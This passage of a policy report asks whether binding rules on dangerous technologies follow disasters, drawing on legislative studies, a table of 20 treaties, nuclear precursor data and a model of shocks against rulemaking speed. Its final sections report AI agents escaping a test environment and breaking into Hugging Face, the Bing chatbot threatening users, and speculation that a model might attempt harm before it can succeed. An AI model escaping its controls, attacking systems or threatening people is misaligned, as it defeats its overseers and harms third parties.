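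The findings also depend on which laws are counted. *Financial Crises and Legislation* (Ohlrogge 2022) ranked laws using a citation-based method similar to the way search engines rank web pages. The pattern of laws following crises was strong for American securities laws but far weaker for banking laws. Romano thinks the paper's list of banking laws is unsuitable for testing her claim.

The securities result matches an older, less formal survey, Banner's *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, which covers 300 years of English and American history. Banner found that most major new regulation came right after a crash. He lists six periods of falling prices in eighteenth-century England, and Parliament considered new regulation during or just after five of them. He argues that many people always distrust speculators, but in good times too many others are making money for the critics to win.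 He also notes that some crashes led to no regulation.

Counting more kinds of events as shocks would raise the share of laws that followed one. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven major American laws passed between 1913 and 2020 and finds that their triggers included close elections and a merger of large banks, as well as crises and a pandemic. Elections and mergers are so frequent that a researcher who counts them as triggers will seldom find a law without one. The paper also concludes that predicting which events will lead to a law is nearly impossible.

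### Natural hazards in 85 countries

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether countries that suffer more from natural hazards improve their policies more. In 2005, governments adopted the Hyogo Framework for Action, a plan for reducing losses from such hazards. Participating countries graded their own progress on 22 activities, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement).

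For each of 85 countries, the researchers calculated how much the average grade changed between 2007–11 and 2011–15. They compared this change with the number of floods, storms, earthquakes and other events in 2007–11, and with the deaths and economic losses those events caused and the number of people they affected. A death toll that is normal in one country may be exceptional in another, so they divided each figure by the country's long-run average.

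About 74 per cent of the countries reported improvement and 20 per cent reported a decline. But countries that had suffered more than usual did not improve more than the others. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative, and the overall result held when the researchers controlled for income, hazard type and starting grades. Japan's economic losses were more than three times their 30-year average, largely because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, and its grade did not change. Chile's losses were more than five times their average, and its grade rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest rise. The largest, 1.55 points, was in Swaziland, where hazards had affected fewer people than usual.

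The grades are a weak measure because officials graded their own countries. The researchers checked the grades of only two countries, Swaziland and Chile. The grades also cover planning, education and early warning, and a country can improve all of these without creating a legal duty. Eight years is a short period, and legislatures cannot ban natural hazards as they can technologies.

Two features of the design could also hide a real effect. A government that responded quickly to a flood in 2008 might already have raised its grade for 2007–11, which would make its later improvement look smaller. The study also left out nine countries with no recorded hazard event in those years, so it compared countries that had suffered more than usual with countries that had suffered less. The result is good evidence against the idea that more damage reliably brings more reform, but weaker evidence on whether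 countries would have improved without any disasters.

### Ignored warnings and false alarms

To regulate before a disaster, a government has to act on a warning, and governments have often failed to do so. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and its 2001 predecessor cover dozens of hazards. In most cases, governments had early warnings but took no preventive action.

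The delays could last for generations. In one of the agency's cases, five workers died in New Jersey in October 1924 after exposure to a new lead additive for petrol. The following year, public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The makers resumed sales after suspending them for about a year, and the United States did not completely ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. In another case, doctors in Minamata, Japan, reported in 1956 the first victims of what turned out to be mercury poisoning from a chemical factory. The factory kept releasing mercury until 1968, and a general treaty on mercury took effect only in 2017.

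These histories show how long a lag can be when the harm is slow and scattered. They cannot be used to estimate how often governments ignore warnings, because the editors chose most of them as examples of ignored warnings.

When the agency prepared its 2001 volume, it asked industry representatives for examples of precautionary action that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner then searched for such examples systematically in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm and concluded that only four were: the American swine flu scare of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of maize. These findings weaken one argument for waiting for a disaster before acting, which is that most warnings turn out to be false.

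About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, which had damaged mountain spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. The evidence for another third was still uncertain. Most of the rest were either alarms that regulators had never acted on, such as the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, or cases in which the regulated activity carried some other risk.

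The figure of four rests on a strict definition, which a case met only if regulators had taken mandatory action and later evidence had shown, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that the suspected risk did not exist. Harmlessness is often hard to prove, so a needless rule can stay in the uncertain group for decades. The 88 cases are also accusations, many of them from a few books by critics of regulation. Calculating the share of precautionary rules that proved needless would require a list of all such rules, so four out of 88 should not be read as that share. The study does show that most of the critics' best-known examples were poor.

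### Twenty rules under two definitions

There may be no comparable count for arms control or technological safety. The closest evidence on treaties concerns rivers. Candau and Gbandi (2023), in *When Climate Change Determines International Agreements*, studied treaties on shared rivers among 124 countries between 1961 and 2007. They found that a one-degree Celsius rise made a treaty 2 per cent more likely from one year to the next, but 16.6 per cent more likely over several decades. Gradual pressure on water supplies seems to have led governments to sign treaties without a sudden disaster, although sharing a river is a different problem from restraining a weapon.

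*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) puts the number of existing treaties at more than 250,000, and anyone counting those on dangerous technologies would have to pick them out of that total. Its main finding is that most kinds of treaty have not achieved their aims, except those on trade and finance and those with means of enforcement, so even a complete count of rules would not measure safety.

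The table below covers 20 of the rules described above, all of which entered into force. The strict verdict uses the definition of "following" given at the start: the shock involved the same hazard as the rule, and there is a record that it influenced the rule's makers. For the loose verdict, it is enough that an alarming event on the same general subject occurred within about ten years before adoption. "Partly" in the drafts column means that an earlier rule, plan, guideline or related bill existed, but no text close to the final one.

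| Rule | Trigger | Time from trigger to adoption | Draft before trigger | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague gas declaration, 1899 | None | – | – | No | No |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Gas attacks from 1915 | 10 years 2 months | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Elixir deaths, 1937 | About 8 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Shots at Hope Bay, 1952 | Nearly 8 years | Partly | No | Yes |
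| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Castle Bravo, 1954; Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 9 years 5 months; 9 months | No in 1954; yes in 1962 | Yes | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 4 years 3 months | Partly | No | Yes |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco, 1967 | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 4 years 3 months | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Bomb lost off Spain, 1966 | About 5 years | No | No | Yes |
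| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Dugway sheep deaths, 1968 | 4 years 1 month | No | No | Yes |
| ENMOD Convention, 1977 | Cloud-seeding scandal, 1971–72 | About 5 years | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vienna ozone convention, 1985 | None | – | – | No | No |
| Nuclear accident notification convention, 1986 | Chernobyl, 1986 | 5 months | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone hole, 1985 | 2 years 4 months | Yes | No | Yes |
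| US Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | 1 year 5 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Halabja, 1988 | 4 years 10 months | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japanese sarin law, 1995 | Tokyo subway attack, 1995 | 1 month | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | None | – | – | No | No |
| Oviedo Convention, 1997 | None | – | – | No | No |
| Chinese ban on implanting edited embryos, 2020 | Gene-edited births, 2018 | 2 years 1 month | Partly | Yes | Yes |
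| EU AI Act, 2024 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 1 year 7 months | Yes | No | Yes |

Nine of the 20 rules (45 per cent) followed a shock under the strict definition, and 16 (80 per cent) did under the loose one. Seven rules met only the loose definition. Some, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, came after an event involving a different hazard. Others, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, addressed the same hazard as the event, but other causes mattered more.

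Under a two-year limit like Romano's, only six of the 20 rules (30 per cent) count as following any trigger in the table. China's embryo ban misses the limit by a month.

The strict total also depends on a few doubtful judgments. It rises to 11 rules if the ozone hole is credited with the deep cuts in the Montreal Protocol, and Iraq's attacks with the Chemical Weapons Convention. It falls to seven if the Geneva Protocol is excluded because it came out of a conference on the arms trade, and the test ban because nine years is a long time for the Castle Bravo test to have influenced it. People using the same strict definition could therefore report anything from 35 to 55 per cent.

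The overall share also depends on the mix of rules in the sample. Five of the 15 treaties followed a shock under the strict definition, compared with four of the five national and EU laws. National legislatures may well respond to disasters more readily than diplomatic conferences do, but several of these laws are well known because they followed disasters. The first SOLAS convention would have counted as following the *Titanic* disaster, but it is excluded because the First World War kept it from taking effect.

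Of the nine rules that pass the strict test, all but ENMOD and the sarin law had an earlier text or plan, if the test ban counts as having had a draft by the time of the Cuban missile crisis. This fits the view that shocks lead to binding rules when somebody has already prepared one. But the table leaves out drafts that no government adopted, so it cannot show how much having a draft raises the chance of a binding rule.

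### Shocks missing from the count

A list of rules cannot show what share of shocks led to one, because it leaves out the shocks that led to no rule. A proper count needs a list of shocks compiled without regard to what followed. The database that Nohrstedt and colleagues used comes close for natural hazards. It includes any event that killed at least ten people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. It contains 10,976 such events between 1970 and 2011, about 260 a year. With a threshold that low, the share that led to a binding rule is bound to be tiny. If the list included only events that killed at least 10,000 people, the share would probably be much higher. There is no obviously correct threshold, and one based on deaths can't be applied to near misses.

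How often binding rules followed disasters also depends on whose rules count. The gene-edited births led to a criminal ban in China within about two years, a ban in Japan after more than seven, and no treaty. A researcher could count the scandal as a trigger for binding rules because at least one government acted, or decide that it wasn't one because most did not. Requiring only one government to act sets a very low bar. If each of 193 governments had only a 2 per cent chance of passing a law after a shock, and decided independently, there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one did.

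Lists of shocks can leave out relevant events. A list compiled from newspapers of the time would have missed Aum Shinrikyo's 1990 botulinum attacks and might have recorded the Sverdlovsk outbreak as food poisoning. Events that come to light late, or not at all, rarely lead to rules, so leaving them out makes shocks look more likely to lead to rules than they are.

Fame distorts the list of rules in a similar way, because a law passed after a sinking or a poisoning makes a better story than one passed in a quiet year. Suppose half of all rules followed a shock, and historians wrote about 90 per cent of those but only 30 per cent of the others. Then 75 per cent of the rules in the history books would have followed a shock (0.45 out of 0.60). The 20 rules in the table come mostly from well-known cases, but some of these are well known because defenders of foresight publicised them, so the bias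 could run in either direction.

### Shocks too common to test

When shocks are frequent, almost every rule follows one. The largest data set on this problem comes from accounting. In *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018) searched newspapers and legal records from 26 countries for 1800 to 2015 and found 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 new regulations. The 26 countries together averaged 4.2 scandals a year until 1969 and 33.1 a year from 1970.

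If the scandals had been spread evenly across the countries and had occurred at random times, a new regulation before 1970 would have had about a 28 per cent chance of coincidentally following a scandal in the same country within two years. After 1970, the chance would have been about 92 per cent. The number of regulations that followed scandals would therefore have risen sharply even if scandals had no influence on regulators.

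Hail and colleagues used a better test, asking whether past scandals help predict new regulations after accounting for the number of regulations in earlier years. Scandals did help predict regulations over the whole period, and in separate tests the pattern was significant in 14 of the 26 countries. But when the researchers divided the years into periods, scandals predicted regulation only between 1946 and the early 1970s. They note that scandals and regulations have since become so frequent that the test has less power to detect a link.

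New regulations also predicted more scandals, significantly so in 15 countries. Companies may have moved their misconduct to areas the new rules did not cover, as critics of crisis law-making would expect. The rules may also have turned previously legal conduct into a scandal. If regulation can lead to scandals, a scandal that comes before one law may be a result of an earlier law.

### Laws that would have come anyway

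Even a perfect list of shocks and rules would not show which rules governments would have adopted anyway. Suppose that every disaster brings a law forward by three years and has no other effect. Every law would then follow a disaster and pass the strict test, because the record would show that the disaster hastened it. Yet a few years later the country would have the same laws as if the disasters had never happened. Having the laws three years earlier could still save many lives, but the fact that a law followed a shock would not mean that it needed one to be adopted.

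Comparing countries can show roughly how much an event sped up a rule. If China would otherwise have banned the implantation of edited embryos only when Japan did, the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018 brought its ban forward by about five and a half years. But Japanese legislators also knew about the births, and Japan might have taken longer without them.

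## Whether small incidents come before catastrophes

A government that waits for a shock before it regulates is betting that the first shock will be small and that people will recognise it as a precursor, a smaller incident with the same cause as a later, larger one.

### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that small accidents come before serious ones has a long history in factories. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers drew these figures as a triangle, and many concluded that they could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents.

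Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original data are not available. Fred Manuele, the best-known critic of the triangle, found that Heinrich had changed the ratio in later editions without explaining why, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. Taubitz, the global safety director of General Motors in the late 1980s, told Safety+Health that the hazards killing the company's workers were unrelated to sprains and strains. He said the triangle was a "huge barrier" when his team tried to explain this to senior managers, who expected deaths to disappear along with minor injuries.

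A weaker version of Heinrich's claim, that small incidents help predict deaths, has better support. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used reports from more than 25,000 American mines between 2000 and 2012 and found that a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there the next. More severe incidents generally predicted deaths more strongly than mild ones, although this pattern depended on how the researchers classified severity. Small incidents can therefore identify a dangerous mine, but preventing sprains might not prevent deaths, because bad management could cause both.

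### Precursors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studies small incidents in a way that avoids some of these problems. In 1978, a review committee recommended that the agency analyse minor events at power plants for signs of how a serious accident might begin. The NRC set up a programme to do this in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

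Owners of US nuclear plants must report certain failures and unplanned shutdowns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Analysts discard about 85 per cent of the reports as unimportant and examine the rest, often with a computer model of the plant. If a backup generator was broken for three months, for example, they calculate how much this raised the chance of damage to the reactor core. An event generally counts as a precursor if the figure is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand. Incidents are therefore ranked by how close they came to a catastrophe, so an event that hurt nobody can rank very high.

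The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists 11 significant precursors in the 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident. In one of them, in September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open. The same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. After the Davis-Besse incident, an engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

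NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. This is reassuring, but counting incidents is not enough, because two of the 74 accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk.

Such analysis depends on the accuracy of its models. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared the predictions of nuclear safety models with a record of 99 nuclear events from 1952 to 2009. The models underestimated the frequency of events costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

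### The arithmetic of heavy tails

The models were so far off because they assumed very large losses are much rarer than they are. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, so human height has what statisticians call a thin tail. Wars and nuclear accidents have heavy tails, so a few events are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical one.

A common description of a heavy tail is the power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−*a*). A smaller exponent *a* means a heavier tail. If an event reaches size 10, the chance that it also reaches 1,000 is 1,000^(−*a*) divided by 10^(−*a*), or 100^(−*a*). That is 1 per cent when *a* is 1 and 10 per cent when *a* is 0.5. Only the ratio of the two sizes matters, so an event that reaches 20 has the same chance of reaching 2,000.

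Researchers have measured the exponent for several hazards, but many report the exponent for events of exactly size *x*, which is one higher than *a*. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* gives about 2 for wars, so *a* is about 1. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) uses data on 13,274 fatal attacks from 1968 to 2008. It gives 2.4 ± 0.2 for attacks that killed at least ten people, so *a* is about 1.4. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) gives *a* directly, as 0.4 for the cost of nuclear accidents.

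The table shows what these exponents imply if events are independent and nobody learns from them. A "small" event is 1 to 100 times the threshold, and a "huge" event is larger.

| Hazard | *a* | Chance that an event is huge | Average number of small events before the first huge one | Chance of a huge event among the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks (deaths) | 1.4 | 0.16% | About 630 | 2% |
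| Wars (deaths) | 1 | 1% | 99 | 10% |
| Nuclear accidents (cost) | 0.4 | 16% | About 5 | 82% |

On these figures, a government that waits for a small terrorist attack before acting will almost certainly see one before a huge attack, and may learn something useful from the small one. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) notes that the power law for wars suggests large wars may be scaled-up versions of small ones, with the same underlying causes.

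There may be only a handful of small nuclear accidents before a huge one. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, found that the 2011 Fukushima accident caused nearly 60 per cent of the damage from all 174 accidents in their database, which goes back to 1946. The rate of accidents per reactor dropped significantly after Chernobyl, which suggests that the industry learned from that catastrophe.

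The nuclear exponent is the least certain of the three because it comes from Fukushima's share of the total, so it depends heavily on one accident. If *a* were 0.6, the chance that an accident is huge would be 6 per cent instead of 16. Some evidence also suggests that the power law understates the extremes. *Multiple Outlier Detection* concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are "dragon kings", events too big to fit the same pattern as the rest. If they have different causes, studying small accidents will reveal less about them.

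### Which hazards give warning

Small incidents are most useful when they are frequent, share a cause with large incidents and leave a record. Mining and nuclear power mostly meet these conditions, because the same kinds of equipment fail at many sites and the law requires owners to report the failures.

Deliberate attacks are different because attackers hide their failures. The database of 13,274 attacks includes only those that killed someone, so it would leave out Aum Shinrikyo's botulinum releases in 1990, which killed no one. After a failed attempt, the attackers can change their method, while the authorities may not know there was an attempt. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* reports that the power law holds whatever weapon attackers use, but its examples are explosives, firearms, arson and knives, which may be a poor guide to an attack with a contagious disease.

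The size of a disease outbreak depends less on how many people the germ first reaches than on how many each of them infects. If each case leads to 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one person ends after about ten cases on average. If each case leads to three others on average, and the number varies at random (a Poisson distribution), there is a 6 per cent chance that the outbreak dies out by luck, leaving a small cluster as a warning, and a 94 per cent chance that it grows until immunity or countermeasures stop it. A hazard like this can therefore cause a pandemic without any smaller incident before it. The same concern applies to a mirror bacterium that could survive outdoors, because nobody could recall it after the first leak.

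Some hazards may have no small version. Physicists have considered whether empty space is in an unstable state that could suddenly change, which is called vacuum decay. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, list this among events that would destroy the Earth. There could be no partial vacuum decay to learn from. Nuclear war is a less extreme case, since a limited war is possible but could escalate before anyone could write a treaty. For such hazards, any lessons have to come from near misses instead of small disasters.

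### Why people waste warnings

Many people find near misses reassuring. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to judge a manager whose space mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

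Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect people's own choices. In one experiment, described in their supplement, they gave two groups the same data on how often equipment failed, but told only one group about earlier near misses. The people who knew about the near misses were more willing to take the risky option, and the danger felt smaller to them.

Surviving a danger is usually only weak evidence that it is less dangerous than people feared. Suppose an engineer thinks a launch is equally likely to have a 1 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of disaster, which gives an average estimate of 5.5 per cent. After three safe launches, that estimate should fall only to 4.9 per cent. If one of those launches escaped disaster by luck, the engineer should probably raise the estimate.

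A later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened (abstract reprinted in Schneier 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from AIHA, an American workplace health association, says that the first, reassuring interpretation is much more common. Kennedy and Khrushchev were unusual in heeding the near miss of October 1962.

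Even when people are alarmed, they may blame the wrong cause, as the Japanese police did at first after the Matsumoto sarin attack. People often first attribute an incident to an individual's mistake or crime, and once they have settled on that explanation, they have less reason to look for a cause that could lead to another incident.

Missed warnings matter much more for hazards with heavy tails. Suppose each event has a probability *p* of being huge, and people correctly interpret a fraction *r* of the small ones. The chance that they get at least one useful warning before the first huge event is *r*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*r*(1 − *p*) + *p*]. If people correctly interpret one small event in five, this chance is 95 per cent for wars and about 52 per cent for nuclear accidents. If they correctly interpret every small event, it rises to 99 per cent and 84 per cent. Better investigation would therefore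 help most with nuclear accidents, but even perfect investigation would leave about a one in six chance that the first event was huge.

### The anthropic shadow

If a past catastrophe had prevented humans from existing, nobody would be here to find evidence of it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on the historical record will therefore underestimate the risk of extinction.

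Their example is a supervolcano that has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in a given period, with humans having a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, the volcano would erupt on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those, as well as on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets where anyone is left to study the past, only 50, or about 9 per cent, have had an eruption. The true chance of 50 per cent is 5.5 times higher. This gap grows as eruptions become deadlier, and if they always killed everyone, survivors would find no eruptions in their planet's past.

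Ćirković and colleagues apply the argument mainly to natural hazards, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars, for which scientists rely on geological records. They say people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events certain to cause extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom had already tried to avoid the problem by using the ages of planets. If catastrophes like vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed relatively late. From this they calculated that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years.

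Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record needs no correction for survivorship bias. Survivors tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest, but their long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, because people are less likely to survive when eruptions are frequent. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out.

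Let *P* be the chance of an eruption in each period and *Q* the chance of surviving one. The chance of a history with *k* eruptions in *n* periods, all of them survived, is proportional to *P*^*k* × (1 − *P*)^(*n* − *k*) × *Q*^*k*. The best estimate of *P* is the value that makes this history most likely. The factor *Q*^*k* is the same for every value of *P*, so it doesn't affect the estimate. The other factors are the same as for a coin that came up heads *k* times in *n* tosses, so the best estimate of *P* is *k*/*n*.

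The figure of 5.5 correctly compares the true rate with what survivors would typically find, but it assumes the true rate is already known. It does not apply to a geologist, who has to estimate the true rate from the record. Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and was never in danger from its volcanoes. The Martian and the geologist have the same evidence about eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate.

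The main dispute is over whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. One defence of the shadow is that they may not, because they could never have observed their own absence. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, answers with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival is not evidence, the player has no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. But a player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 0.1 per cent chance. A reader who defended the shadow in the comments later withdrew the argument.

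The objections are convincing for long-standing hazards, but they give little reassurance about new technologies, because the record is so short. Two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and there has been no nuclear war between nuclear powers in the 77 years since. Even if that record is free of bias, it rules out only an annual risk above about 3.8 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. By the same calculation, ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only an annual risk above 26 per cent for a new technology.

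## What happens when hazards develop faster than shocks occur

A government that relies on shocks to prompt rules needs one to come early enough to leave time for rulemaking. If a new technology makes the hazard develop faster, legislatures and treaty conferences don't automatically work faster too.

### A simple model of the race

The numbers in this model are invented for illustration. Suppose shocks arrive at random, *r* per year on average, and each has a chance *q* of leading to a binding rule. The rule takes *L* years to make, and the hazard can cause a catastrophe after *T* years. The rule is in time only if a shock that leads to it occurs within the first *T* − *L* years. The chance of this is 1 − e^(−*qr*(*T* − *L*)) if *T* is greater than *L*, and zero otherwise.

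The table uses *q* = 0.4 throughout.

| Shocks per year (*r*) | Years to make a rule (*L*) | Years until catastrophe (*T*) | Chance of a rule in time | Chance if *T* is only an average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 30 | 63% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 18% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 63% | 46% |

In the third row, the hazard develops five times faster than in the first, and shocks occur five times as often. An average of three shocks still occur before the catastrophe, but the chance of a rule in time falls from 63 to 18 per cent because lawmakers still need five years to make one. If they needed only one year, the chance would return to 63 per cent.

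Five years is a realistic estimate of how long a treaty takes after a shock. For the five treaties that followed a shock under the strict definition used earlier, the median time from trigger to adoption was four years and three months (treating the Cuban missile crisis as the trigger for the test ban), and ratification took longer. For the four national laws, the median was about a year. All nine are successes, so a typical attempt probably takes longer.

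Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. Nobody knows *T* in advance, so the last column treats the catastrophe as equally likely to strike in any year, with *T* as the average wait. The value of *q* could rise as people prepare drafts, or fall as the public gets used to shocks. If losses are heavy-tailed, the first shock may be the catastrophe. A foresight rule requires no shock, but if *T* is six years and *L* is five, work on it would have to begin within a year.

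The model also assumes that a rule works as soon as it takes effect. Police can seize a pathogen that someone held before a ban, but nobody can recall software that thousands of people have copied. A rule on a hacking tool may therefore have to take effect before the tool is released, not just before someone uses it to cause a catastrophe.

### Whether AI speeds up other hazards

AI could shorten *T* for many hazards by making expert work cheap. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold each year if recent trends hold. At that minimum rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. Governments set up a negotiating body for the Pandemic Agreement five years ago and still cannot sign it. In five years at the same rate, the cost of an AI task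 would fall about a thousandfold.

Genewein and colleagues stress that these trends may not last, and that attackers may need the newest and most expensive models to beat defenders who also use AI. Cheap computing also doesn't remove physical obstacles. An AI model might have corrected some of Aum Shinrikyo's mistakes, but the group would still have had to grow the right organism and spread it.

Biological hazards could fall in the second row of the table, where the danger comes sooner but shocks do not become more frequent, because attackers hide their failures and a pandemic may have no precursor. People who expect AI to assist a biological attack point out that safeguards on leading models are imperfect and that users can remove them from open models, which anyone can download.

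Cyberattacks look more like the third row. They are frequent and many become known, so faster attackers also produce more shocks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in November 2026, in *Cyber chief*, that the country faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such an attack might not be a catastrophe, but if *T* were two years, a rule that took five years would come too late. A rule that took one year would need two and a half shocks a year to have a 63 per cent chance of being in time.

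AI research may itself be speeding up. A November 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that public evidence could not rule out that, within a couple of years, progress would become too fast for people to assess catastrophic risks and react to them (quoted in Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*).

### The argument about warning shots

People who work on AI policy disagree about whether a warning shot would help. In 2026 some advocates of halting work on the most capable models published a pessimistic analysis. They argue that, to help, an event would have to be likely, visceral, sudden, unexpected and early enough to leave time for a response. People would also have to attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development. The analysis does not score an eighth criterion, that a suitable policy is ready, because it depends little on the event.

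An AI-assisted pandemic would be visceral, but it might be impossible to show that AI had contributed. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen designed with AI might carry no sign of AI's involvement. The best evidence would be an AI company's records, which the company might have deleted or want to hide. A careful attacker could also split the work between accounts or use an open model. Even if investigators proved AI's role, governments might want more AI to help develop vaccines.

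According to the analysis, an attack on critical infrastructure is in some respects a more promising trigger for binding rules. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and the shutdown that followed caused shortages and panic buying. The attack made a stronger impression than one in 2015 that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. But cyberattacks are now so familiar that another may not surprise anyone. The public might also blame a hostile government instead of AI, or companies might respond by buying AI for defence.

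If an event had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the seven criteria, it would have a 21 per cent chance of meeting all seven. With five such events, the chance that at least one would meet all seven rises to 69 per cent. The 69 per cent figure is too high if the events fail for the same reason, such as the public wanting AI for protection.

The standard for success is also demanding, because it requires restraints on AI development. A cyberattack that led to a good law on software security would count as a failure, even though someone worried mainly about cyberattacks would consider it a success.

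Another objection is that an event becomes a warning only when people interpret it as one. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users, and many people found it funny. Near misses often reassure people, and an incompetent machine's failed attempt to cause harm is even easier to dismiss. Some campaigners conclude that they have to explain the danger beforehand, so that people recognise a small disaster as a warning when it happens.

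The opposing case is that alarms are likely and that people can prepare to use them. AI models are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so a dangerous model might attempt something beyond its abilities and fail visibly. Companies also replace models often, which could lead a model to act before it was capable of succeeding. A visible failure would let policymakers respond to an actual event instead of a forecast. It would also give engineers details they could use to prevent the next one, whether or not policymakers acted.

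An incident in July 2026 supports the prediction that alarms will occur. AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* describes reports of similar behaviour at other companies and the "policy and regulatory whirlwind" that followed. AI was clearly involved, so attribution was much easier than it would be in a pandemic.

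The first legal steps after the Hugging Face incident relied on existing law. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, saying the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August and California on 30 September. These steps could lead to penalties but do not create new rules for AI agents.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

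The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026 is testing whether warnings lead to rules. On 22 June, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). In August, American agencies reported an "active threat" from hackers using AI-generated scripts to target the controllers that run pumps and other industrial equipment (Greig, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, 2026). That month, more than 100 signatories of an open letter warned of a "limited window" to prepare (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*).

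Many of the attacks involved ARTEX, an open-source program whose AI agents search computer systems for weaknesses. Security teams use such programs to test their own defences. ARTEX came out in July, and the FBI has traced malicious use back to at least August. The code disappeared from the software-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 90 per cent of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers, but the program kept spreading after the code was removed.

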